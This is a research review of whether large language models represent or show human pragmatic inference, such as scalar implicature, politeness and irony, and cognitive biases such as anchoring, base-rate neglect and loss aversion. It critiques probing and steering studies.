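*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, May 2026) tested scalar diversity in six models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families, using 60 word pairs in 100 sentences each. For example, a model had to judge whether "The movie is good" implies "The movie is not excellent". Some combinations of model and prompt produced a human-like gradient, with fewer implicatures for the weaker pairs, while others produced no gradient. When Qwen2-7B judged one conclusion at a time, it showed a clear gradient with all three prompts, with slopes of −1.2 to −2.3. When it chose between two conclusions, the slope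 was practically zero for two of the three prompts.

A model that picks the implicature for nearly every pair will produce a flat line even if it has the gradient. When the probabilities of the two conclusions were compared instead, the Qwen2 models rarely preferred the implicature, "The movie is not excellent", perhaps just because negative sentences are less common.

In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels it. For example, "Some places nail them for tax" implies that not all places do, until the speaker adds, "I think they all do that now." Models did as well as people on implicatures that depend on the word "some". On implicatures from real telephone conversations, people recognised 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%.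 To count as updating its beliefs, a model had to recognise the implicature and then become less confident in it after the cancellation. The best model did both for 40% of the telephone examples, compared with 72% for people. The human and model scores aren't strictly equivalent, because the researchers judged people's ratings relative to each person's own average.

In the most useful control, which removed the utterance, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still favoured the "not all" statement for every "some" example. Apparently, statements such as "not all places nail them for tax" were plausible without any hint from a speaker. A probe trained on such examples could score perfectly by detecting plausible statements. Researchers should therefore include texts in which "all" is the more plausible answer even without the utterance, and check that the probe's reading falls when the speaker cancels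 the "not all" implication.

Kou and colleagues reported in October that reasoning often removes the implicature. They told models that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether the models would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". They also tested "or", which usually suggests "not both". They kept each model's weights fixed and varied how much it reasoned in writing before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. In Qwen3-32B, the share of answers that included the implicature fell by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". In GPT-5, it fell by 21 and 19 points. In four of the open models, more reasoning led to less literal readings, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 the direction of the effect depended on the answer format.

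The researchers also cut the written reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B drew the "some" implicature 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after the full reasoning. But reasoning often helped with implicatures that depend on the situation, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points.

This is nearly the reverse of the human experiments, in which people became more literal when they had less time. The models still have some information about how ordinary listeners interpret sentences, since they often drew the implicature early and then rejected it while reasoning. OLMo-3's base model drew the implicature 76% of the time, but the figure fell to 40% after fine-tuning on written reasoning. A probe for implicature should therefore read the activations before any reasoning begins, and researchers should also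 test the base model.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the politeness model to the choices of Claude, Gemini and GPT models. The models read about someone who had baked a cake or written a poem, were given the speaker's honest rating of it, and picked one of eight remarks. The parameter φ measures how strongly a speaker projects a preference for being informative over being kind. By default, φ was about 0.2 higher for models that reasoned before answering than for models that didn't. Instructions to be informative or kind changed φ much more in models than in people, whose φ was 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind.

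The weight the models gave to information under each instruction resembled the human pattern, but the weights they gave to kindness and appearances did not. Those weights are hard to compare exactly because the human participants saw the speaker's honest opinion on a scale of 0 to 3 hearts and the models saw it on a scale of 1 to 5 stars, so the size of one unit of kindness differs. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and Hawkins which found that models overused hedging and indirectness where people preferred to build rapport. Remarks written by people would therefore be better training texts for a politeness probe than remarks written by a model.

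### What activations contain

Cho's earlier study, from April, does use activations, but its evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Cho took the difference between activations for sentences such as "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun", then added this direction to the activations for the matching "some" sentence. Cho counted an item as pragmatic if the result was closer to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence. Steering every word pair with the same strength erased the original differences between pairs. When Cho steered the higher-graded pairs more strongly, the readings correlated with those before steering at 0.27 to 0.39.

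Cho concludes that the models encode scalar diversity. But Cho set the steering strength according to the grades, and this choice produced some of the gradient. Weaker steering also preserves more of the original activations. The direction may mostly represent negation, since the two sentences differ by the word "not". Cho changed only stored activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the models use the direction when they interpret text.

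*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) offers a better test of pragmatic inference. Kwon trained probes to detect whether someone sharing a finished project wants recognition or criticism. The final message was identical in both cases, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now", and only an earlier clause differed. On new wordings, the probe was 100% accurate in Qwen2.5-3B, while a word-count classifier was 48% accurate.

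In a harder version, the speaker never stated a preference and said the project was either "a birthday present for my mom" or "going in my portfolio". Probes were 87% to 95% accurate across six models, compared with 65% for word counts. Warmth may explain some of this accuracy, because presents sound warmer than portfolios. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5-3B and 63% in Llama-8B. That is decent evidence that the models infer what a speaker wants, but the rational-agent baseline also includes wants. A rational agent would have more use for criticism of a portfolio than of a present it is about to give away.

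The same experiment distinguishes understanding what someone wants from acting on it. Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who had made clear they wanted recognition. Steering raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. The effective steering direction came from a later layer than the one where the probe worked best.

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied irony by steering models instead of probing them. They built steering directions from the difference between figurative sentences and plain image captions, then had four models continue other captions in up to six languages. Steering significantly increased metaphor in 88% of model-language combinations, irony in 58% and sarcasm in 38%. In Qwen3-8B's English output, metaphor rose from 35% to 65% and irony from 0.2% to 2.8%, while sarcasm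 stayed at 0.4%.

This doesn't show that models represent irony poorly. A caption about a dog on a beach gives little opportunity for irony, and producing irony is a different task from recognising it. A successful irony probe, meanwhile, might be detecting only typical markers of sarcasm. *CEI* describes how classifiers trained on posts that their writers had tagged as sarcastic learned such markers, which differ substantially from how speakers intend sarcasm. John's remark about the student has no such marker. A fair test would keep his words the same and change only her exam result.

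Results for other figures of speech suggest that irony may not have a single direction. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026), probes trained to detect rhetorical questions on Twitter or Reddit scored about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other site, where 0.5 is chance. But when probes from the two sites ranked the same questions, their top choices often overlapped by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One kind of probe responded to a long argument and another to the grammar of a single question.

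The causal evidence is stronger for metaphor. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, compared sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". Replacing a small part of the activations at the full stop reversed about 80% of the "literal" and "metaphoric" labels given by two models. The prompt had asked for those labels, so the activations might represent the answer as much as the metaphor. However, steering also made the models' freer explanations more metaphorical.

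A similar method could test politeness more directly. Suppose Mara, the bicycle owner from earlier, tastes a one-star cake and is about to describe it, either to the baker or to a friend who has never met the baker. A speaker who only wants to inform would use the same words with both listeners. The researcher could train a regression to recover φ from the activations, using simulated speakers whose φ is known, and then use it to estimate φ just before Mara speaks. If the network has learned about politeness, φ should be lower when she is talking to the baker, and lower still if the baker is her boss. Steering φ down should make her predicted remark gentler without changing the network's prediction of how many stars she would give the cake.

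## Systematic errors of judgement

An error of judgement is a mistaken belief, unlike a polite understatement, whose speaker knows the truth. Psychologists can predict the direction of these errors, and logic or Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to compare them with, which makes them attractive as human signatures. However, capable models no longer make many of them, and the broadest attempt to find them inside language models probably found something else.

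### Five errors and their benchmarks

| Error | Example | What the rational-agent baseline requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | People guess that a voyage took longer after seeing the number 45 on a slot machine than after seeing 20. | An irrelevant number changes nothing. |
| Framing | People accept surgery with a 90% survival rate but refuse it when it has a 10% mortality rate. | Equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice. |
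| Base-rate neglect | People guess that a man who loves mathematical puzzles is an engineer, even in a group made up mostly of lawyers. | Bayes' rule combines the description with the make-up of the group. |
| Conjunction fallacy | People think a political activist is more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller". | P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). |
| Belief bias | People accept "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" because the conclusion is true. | Validity depends only on the form of the argument. |

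The human evidence is strong for most of these errors. The first Many Labs project, which repeated classic experiments with 36 groups of participants, reproduced anchoring and framing in 2014. The anchoring effect was stronger than in the original study, and the framing effect was weaker. The second project reproduced a different framing effect in 2018, also weaker than the original. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites meta-analyses that support anchoring, framing and the conjunction fallacy, and describes base-rate neglect as robust but sensitive to how the experimenter presents the numbers. Experiments on belief bias go back to at least 1983.

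Some of these answers are less irrational than they look. A listener who hears "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, just as listeners often take "some" to mean "not all". A surgeon who mentions the survival rate rather than the death rate may be hinting that the operation is a good idea. A number in a question can be evidence about the answer, which is why anchoring experiments take the number from an obviously random source, such as a slot machine.

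Anchoring also has a graded measure. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) sets a high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and a low one at the true value divided by 1.5, then calculates

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. If the voyage took 30 days, the anchors are 45 and 20. Someone who guesses 33 days after the high anchor and 27 after the low one has an index of 0.20 / 0.81, or about 0.25. The paper calculates the index separately for irrelevant and informative anchors. A rational agent that doesn't know the answer should score 0 with irrelevant anchors but may score above 0 with informative ones.

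### A base-rate problem

Suppose a group contains 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Someone picks Jack from the group at random and describes him as a lover of carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Say the description fits 80% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Jack is an engineer is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

If the group has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers instead, the probability is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. A person who ignores the group's make-up says 80% both times. In a 1973 experiment of this kind by Kahneman and Tversky, people gave nearly the same answers for both groups.

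Most people find the problem easier when it is stated in counts. The description fits 24 of the 30 engineers and 14 of the 70 lawyers, so 24 of the 38 people it fits are engineers. Huang and colleagues note in their review that this format reduces base-rate neglect in people and in language models.

The error can also be partial. One way to describe this is to give the base rate a weight γ:

odds of engineer = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7)^γ

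A γ of 1 is Bayes' rule, and a γ of 0 is complete neglect of the base rate. A γ of 0.5 gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, or 72%. Switching from the first group to the second multiplies the odds by 5.44^γ, however well the description fits engineers, so a researcher can estimate γ from two versions of one text without knowing people's stereotype of engineers.

Of the five errors, base-rate neglect may be the least likely to arise without human data. A network trained to predict what comes next does worse if it ignores how common things are, so training favours learning base rates well. If the network still represents a judge who neglects them, it probably learned about such judges from people. Anchoring is much less specific to humans, because any number a network has just read may pull its predictions towards that number. Belief bias falls in between. In ordinary writing, arguments with true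 conclusions are probably valid more often than others, so any reasoner that is poor at logic could reasonably treat a plausible conclusion as evidence that the argument is valid.

### What the CogBias probes read

*CogBias* tries to locate such errors in a model's activations. Huang and colleagues sort biases into four families: judgement, which includes anchoring and base-rate neglect; information processing, which covers how the form of a message affects its reader; social, which covers stereotypes and other effects of prior belief; and response, which covers habits such as choosing the first option. The behavioural tests use paired prompts. In the judgement pairs, only one prompt contains a trigger for the bias.

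Some triggers are questionable. In one pair, a model estimates the chance that a company's new eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The second version adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%. The benchmark counts a shift of more than ten percentage points as bias, but the competitor's success is relevant evidence that would lead a rational agent to raise its estimate.

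For their first probes, on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, Huang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which only one prompt included an instruction to think carefully. The probes were more than 99% accurate even at the first layer, where a model has done hardly any processing. The researchers concluded, correctly, that the probes were detecting the instruction.

Huang and colleagues then added different advice to each prompt, keeping the task the same. In the judgement family, they recommended relying on similar past cases in one prompt, because such heuristics "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and warned in the other that these heuristics "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". Probes trained to tell the prompts apart averaged 97.8% accuracy, ranging from 93.9% for the social family to 99.8% for judgement. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models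 encode cognitive biases as directions in their activations.

The probes more likely detected the advice in the prompts. Within a family, every pair used the same two passages of advice, so a classifier that only counted words could separate the prompts perfectly. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't help, because they contain the same advice. The labels recorded which advice the model had received, not whether it went on to make an error, and the model answered no questions during this experiment. The researchers describe the difference between the prompts as one of "policy toward using that mechanism", which amounts to an instruction when stated in a prompt.

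They argue that near-perfect accuracy in the earliest layers indicates a superficial cue, and this warning sign also remains with the new probes. For judgement, the new probes averaged 99.8% accuracy across the 80 layers, so accuracy can't have been below about 85% at any layer, including the earliest.

Huang and colleagues also applied the probes to each word as the models wrote their answers. The readings usually still showed which advice a model had received, although in Llama the readings for the response family were at chance. The advice therefore continues to affect the activations, but this test doesn't connect the readings to errors either.

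A better probe would be trained on prompts that all contain the same advice, or all contain none, with labels based on the model's answers. Among prompts with the same kind of anchor, it would have to distinguish those where the model's estimate moved from those where it didn't. Researchers could also test whether the existing probes' readings on prompts without advice predict which of those prompts the model gets wrong.

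### Steering and the comparison between models

Steering against the directions the probes learned reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but steering in random directions worked about as well. Huang and colleagues compared each learned direction with 100 random ones of the same size, for four families in two models. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and in three cases the random directions reduced bias slightly more on average. Directions from one family also worked almost as well on the others. The researchers acknowledge that these results could reflect a general disturbance of the model, but they also say the learned directions have a systematic advantage, which is hard to reconcile with those three cases.

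A steered model may give fewer biased answers only because it gives fewer sensible ones. In a preliminary check with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1. The reported reductions in Llama's bias needed strengths of 1.6 to 3. Llama kept its abilities on 25 benchmarks, but the researchers ran those tests at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. They tested Qwen at higher strengths for two of the families, and steering with the judgement direction lowered its benchmark scores by 19 percentage points on average.

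Huang and colleagues also compared the directions in the two models. The average cosine similarity was 0.01, which they take to mean that each model represents bias in its own way. The figure is almost no evidence for this, because the position of a number in one model's activations has no fixed counterpart in another model. Shuffling the positions throughout a network and adjusting its weights to match would produce a network that behaves identically but whose directions have a similarity of about zero to the originals. Both models use 8,192 numbers per token, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero. A similarity of 0.01 is therefore what we would expect by chance, whether or not the models share a representation. For the same reason, the failure of one model's probes on the other doesn't show that their representations differ.

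For a fairer comparison, the researcher could first use unrelated texts to learn a mapping between the two sets of activations, or could check whether the same pairs of biases have similar directions within each model.

The paper's evidence for a shared organisation is no stronger. As steering increased, bias fell along similar curves in both models (r = 0.62). Random disturbance also lowers bias in both models, so the curves would probably resemble each other whatever the directions represented.

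### Anchoring inside four models

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, connected activations to answers much more directly. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 questions with numerical answers. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of Xs that took up the same number of tokens. The model then chose among nine answers, including the correct one and both anchors.

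All four models tested, two Qwen and two Llama, gave answers closer to the anchor. In the tuned Qwen model, a high anchor raised the average answer by about 20% of the range of options and a low one reduced it by 14%. In the tuned Llama model, the corresponding shifts were only 2% and 6%.

To find where the effect arose, the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the correct answer to the anchor:

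m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor

They ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated influence on m. They then ran the control prompt but replaced the activity on all except the top-ranked connections with activity from the anchored prompt. If m stayed close to its control value, those few connections carried most of the effect. The best ranking method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is the best possible score, and random sets of connections did far worse. Connections identified with low anchors also worked for high ones, so each model seems to have one pathway for both.

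This is good evidence of a mechanism, but perhaps not of a human one. The anchor was always among the nine options, so a model could show the effect by copying, that is, by choosing the option that matched the number it had just read. People who anchor also shift towards values near the anchor. Leaving the anchor out of the options would help distinguish this shift from copying.

The layers where anchoring appears also vary. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) traced it to fairly shallow layers. Owusu and colleagues found it in the early layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so a probe for anchoring should cover all the layers of each new model.

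### Errors peculiar to language models

Some systematic errors in language models do not come from human psychology. In *CogBias*, three models answered survey questions whose options appeared in varying order. They picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. When they compared two pieces of text, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which text came first.

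Huang and colleagues attribute the first habit to how developers train chatbots and see no clear human counterpart. That may overstate the difference, since people who answer surveys also favour answers in some positions, and the researchers' prompts for this family draw on the human tendency to give more weight to what comes first. The effect seems to differ from the human one in size. Miscounting the letters in a word is a clearer case of a model-specific error, which models make partly because they receive tokens instead of letters.

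Model tendencies such as choosing option A or miscounting letters can contaminate a probe for human errors. If the anchored answer is usually option A, a model that tends to choose option A will appear to anchor, and a probe trained on its answers will detect option position instead of anchoring. Owusu and colleagues therefore averaged each model's answers over 20 random orderings of the options. These tendencies are also useful as controls, because if a probe for base-rate neglect fires whenever a model miscounts letters, it is detecting mistakes in general.

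### Pretraining or later tuning

If a model learned its errors from human writing, they should originate in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. They could also come from later tuning, when developers train it on instructions and people's ratings of its answers. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that belief bias and two other biases were stronger in tuned models, which suggested that tuning contributed to them.

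Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models' biases come from pretraining or from tuning data. They tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds for each pairing, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data did. On a scale where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 means that they are fully separate, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014.

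Pretraining therefore matters more, but 0.104 is still a weak separation. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the experiment doesn't show that the text they learned from caused the difference. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other people, so it is at least not peculiar to one pair of models.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. On one measure of belief bias, which runs from −1 to 1, both models scored close to zero before tuning. After ordinary tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, the scores of most versions of each model kept the same sign as before. This suggests that tuning brings out a bias and pretraining largely determines its direction.

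Owusu and colleagues also found that their untuned models already showed anchoring, but that tuning changed which connections mattered for it. When they applied the top 5% of connections from the tuned Qwen model to the untuned one, the share of the effect recovered fell from 92% to 29%. A researcher looking for traces of human data should therefore examine the untuned model as well.

### More human preferences, more rational beliefs

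Improving models has affected their preferences and beliefs in opposite ways. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 classic questions, usually 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as whether to bet on unknown odds, and ten concerned beliefs, including base rates, conjunctions and anchoring. They classed each answer as rational, typical of humans or neither.

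On preference questions, the newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to answer rationally, and 27 points more likely to answer as most people do. On belief questions, they were 41 points more likely to be rational and 33 points less likely to make the human error. Larger models differed from smaller ones in similar ways, although the increase in human-like preferences wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

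Some errors disappeared while others persisted. The four leading models always avoided the conjunction fallacy, but Llama 3 70B always showed anchoring bias, and Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer to the base-rate question.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models answer questions about beliefs correctly. They did not test either idea. Memorisation could also explain part of the pattern, because the questions are famous. Textbooks that describe the conjunction fallacy explain the right answer, but those that describe a choice between gambles often report what most people chose. A model that had memorised both would give rational answers about beliefs and human-like answers about preferences.

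Their forecasting experiment is harder to explain by memory. Models saw a graph of a quantity that varied at random around a fixed average and predicted its next values. Each value kept a fraction ρ of the previous value's distance from the average. If the average is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 30, the best forecast is 6. People overestimate ρ, and someone who treats it as 0.6 will forecast 18. Three smaller models made the same error. Three larger ones were close to correct for the next value, but they also overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead.

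Giving the larger models the formula behind the graph made their forecasts more biased, although the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts. On three questions about gambles, a summary of prospect theory with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes reduced the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points. These results are another reason to keep any mention of a bias, even a warning, out of probe texts.

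The 12 models date from 2022 to 2024, and current models are far more capable. If the trend in beliefs has continued, current models will make few of the classic errors in their own answers. Their answers would then be poor evidence of whether they have learned about human error.

### Errors that a model represents but no longer makes

A capable network may still represent an error that it has stopped making. The best evidence so far concerns belief bias. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models to judge arguments about familiar categories, with every combination of valid or invalid form and true or false conclusion. They measured the bias as the average advantage in accuracy when truth and validity agreed. Answering immediately, Qwen3-14B was right about 97.3% of valid arguments with true conclusions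 and 60.9% of those with false ones. For invalid arguments, it scored 97.1% when the conclusion was false and 90.8% when it was true. Its bias was therefore

½ · [(0.973 − 0.609) + (0.971 − 0.908)] ≈ 0.21

When it reasoned in writing first, the bias fell to 0.014.

The researchers then computed a validity direction, the difference between a model's average activations for arguments it called valid and invalid, and a truth direction, the same difference for statements it called true and false. In the two models they examined most closely, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64. This measure is meaningful only between directions in the same model, as these were. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements was at most 0.17 in absolute value. Adding the truth direction could also change a model's verdict on validity, and models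 with more similar validity and truth directions tended to have a stronger bias.

The overlap remained when the models reasoned first, even though the bias had almost vanished. The models apparently still represented validity and truth in similar ways, but with little effect on their answers. But the directions might partly represent the word the model was about to produce, since "valid" and "true" are similar words and the researchers recorded the activations just before the model gave its verdict. Asking for the letters A and B instead, and swapping their meanings halfway through the experiment, would settle this.

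*The First Impression Problem* (2025) offers some support from an error that people don't share, a reasoning model's miscounting of characters. Using only the activations for the question, a non-linear probe predicted with up to 85% accuracy which number the model would give if it answered immediately. Probes also recovered this first answer from later points in the reasoning where the model reconsidered its work. The first answer can therefore persist in the activations while the model works towards a different one.

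A model that answers correctly may therefore still represent the wrong answer, which it might need to predict a person who would get the question wrong. A researcher could give a model the problem about Jack with both versions of the group and estimate γ from its answers. If γ is close to 1, the model follows Bayes' rule. The researcher could then use many descriptions that fit engineers to different degrees to train a regression on the activations, and test whether it recovers the answer of a person who ignored the base rate, which is 80% for Jack. However, this number is also an intermediate step in the correct calculation, since Bayes' rule takes into account how well the description fits. Finding it would suggest that the model represents human error only if the model used it as somebody's final answer.

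## Representing a person's psychology versus showing it

Suppose a probe for loss aversion gives a positive reading while a model processes a passage about Mara, the bicycle owner from earlier, and a coin flip. The model may only have recognised a textbook topic, it may be predicting that Mara will weigh the possible loss more heavily than the gain, or it may itself tend to avoid bets it could lose. The difference matters because a model can represent a lot about people without choosing as they do, and can predict them badly despite training on millions of their books.

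### What a positive reading can mean

Knowledge of a concept is the weakest of these findings. A network trained on psychology textbooks can associate "loss aversion" with "prospect theory", and a probe might detect that association whenever a text resembles a textbook example, even if the network doesn't use the concept to predict anyone's behavior.

An attributed signature is one that the network represents as belonging to a person it is predicting, while an exhibited signature appears in the network's own choices. A network can have either without the other. An attributed signature is better evidence that a network models people, because a network could become cautious about losses for reasons unrelated to people.

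Role-play falls between representing a person's psychology and showing it. The models that Tak and colleagues tested refused to gamble when a prompt told them to act afraid, so their choices showed a fear that the models represented as belonging to a role.

### The same gamble for four choosers

A researcher can separate these possibilities by giving the same gamble to Mara, the model itself, a program that maximises expected value, and a monkey playing for tokens it can swap for food. The earlier pair of texts can be reused, with one offering a choice between $10 and a coin flip for $25 or nothing, and the other presenting the same final amounts as losses. The researcher then measures how much the probe's reading rises from the gain version to the loss version for each chooser.

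| What the probe detects | Model | Mara | Program | Monkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic of loss aversion | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Loss aversion attributed to people | No change | Rises | No change | No change |
| Loss aversion attributed to animals, including people | No change | Rises | No change | Rises |
| The model's own loss aversion | Rises | No change | No change | No change |

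A model that projects its own habits onto everyone would also produce a rise in all four columns. An encyclopedia entry on loss aversion, in which nobody makes a choice, helps distinguish a probe for the topic, which should respond to the entry, from a probe for the model's habits, which should not. The text about the program should state that the program maximises expected value, so that a rise there is clearly a mistake.

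In the version about the model itself, the model has to make the choice, because asking what it would choose is a different test. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they do. Frontier models' predictions about themselves matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own, so they may have been describing AI assistants in general.

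Steering provides a further check. Moving activations along a direction that represents attributed loss aversion should change the model's predictions about Mara but not its own bets.

### What models in 2024 expected of people

No published probe appears to have been tested with this full design, but researchers have applied parts of it to models' answers. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two gambling machines and asked which one a person would pick. They used 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices, with at least 15 people answering each one. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

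When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with expected-value maximisation, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. As a result, its predictions matched the real choices only moderately (0.61). Predictions from more capable models were generally closer to expected-value maximisation, with correlations of 0.57 for the small Llama and 0.80 for the large one. In this experiment, GPT-4o's own choices were much like those it predicted for people.

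Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier but not much more human-like. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these predictions from GPT-4 Turbo, and prospect theory fitted them hardly any better than expected utility theory. According to the best-fitting theory, the model usually predicted choices as if people weighed probabilities correctly, and occasionally ignored the probabilities altogether.

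The prompt may have caused some of this. It told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally should predict the option with the higher expected value. The payment rule is also a problem, because participants received 10% of their result as a bonus and nothing if the result was negative. Somebody who cared only about the bonus would therefore ignore the size of any loss. For example, a coin flip to win $20 or lose $30 has an expected value of −$5, but its average bonus is $1, compared with $0.50 for choosing a certain $5. Some choices that look irrational in this dataset may therefore be sensible, and the dataset is poorly suited to testing for loss aversion.

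The most revealing result comes from a small extra experiment in which the chooser was a monkey. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, compared with about 0.97 for men and women of various ages. The predictions for monkeys were also closer to what people really do, with a correlation of 0.63 instead of about 0.54. Random errors would probably have lowered both figures. GPT-4o seems to have had some information about how real choosers depart from expected value, but it applied that information to monkeys more than to people. (It may also have found the stated goal of maximising dollars less believable for a monkey.)

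Ho and Griffiths call predicting choices from preferences a forward model, and inferring preferences from choices an inverse model. Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could infer preferences, using 47 choices between bags of sweets. If somebody takes a single black sweet over a bag of four other colours, she probably likes black sweets a lot. If there was only one bag to take, we learn nothing about her preferences. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers used the answers to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one colour.

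GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with a formula that applies Bayes' rule to a noisily rational chooser. GPT-4o therefore assumed rationality when it interpreted others, as people do. This supports the suspicion that a network trained on human writing learns how people think about people better than it learns how people choose.

When electric shocks replaced the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to any rational formula's (0.74 at best). People departed somewhat from the formulas in this harder task, and GPT-4o apparently departed in a similar way. This may be a human signature in reasoning about others, although it's unclear what the shared departure consists of.

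Earlier psychologists found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are. GPT-4o's forecasts may contain this same error. Liu and colleagues had no human predictions for the same gambles, so they could not check whether GPT-4o made the error to the same degree as people do or exaggerated it.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the gambling predictions with models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), which had 28 models play a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is about 22. Perfectly rational players who know that everyone else is perfectly rational all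 guess 0.

Kim told the models that they were playing against humans, other AI models or AI models "like you". Twenty-one of the 28 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed clearly higher numbers against humans. The median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. A guess of 20 is best if the other players average 30, so these models did not expect people to be fully rational. The guess is the model's own choice, but it reveals how the model expects its opponents to play.

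Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, which seems too strong. Experiments with this game are famous, and a model trained on descriptions of them would have learned that people usually guess between 22 and 33. The game also measures only how many steps ahead people think, so it doesn't overturn the result on gambles. A model could predict that people stop reasoning early and still predict that they weigh losses and gains equally.

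Predicting individuals remains difficult too. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), models predicted a person's decision from that person's earlier conversation. The best precision was 0.685 for GPT-4.1 and 0.615 for the newer GPT-5.

When reasoning models choose between gambles themselves, their choices have become less like people's. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of frontier reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. This exaggerates the usual gap, because the researchers used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably brought out people's departures from expected value.

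Models built for conversation were less rational than the reasoning models but still didn't behave much like people. No frontier model had a correlation with people above 0.42, and the conversational models reacted more strongly than people did to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. A researcher who looks for loss aversion in a reasoning model's behavior will therefore probably find little, regardless of how well the model represents human psychology.

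Human-like choices can also come from a different process. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam, with the purchase described as either a treat or routine. All the models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, as people do. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price.

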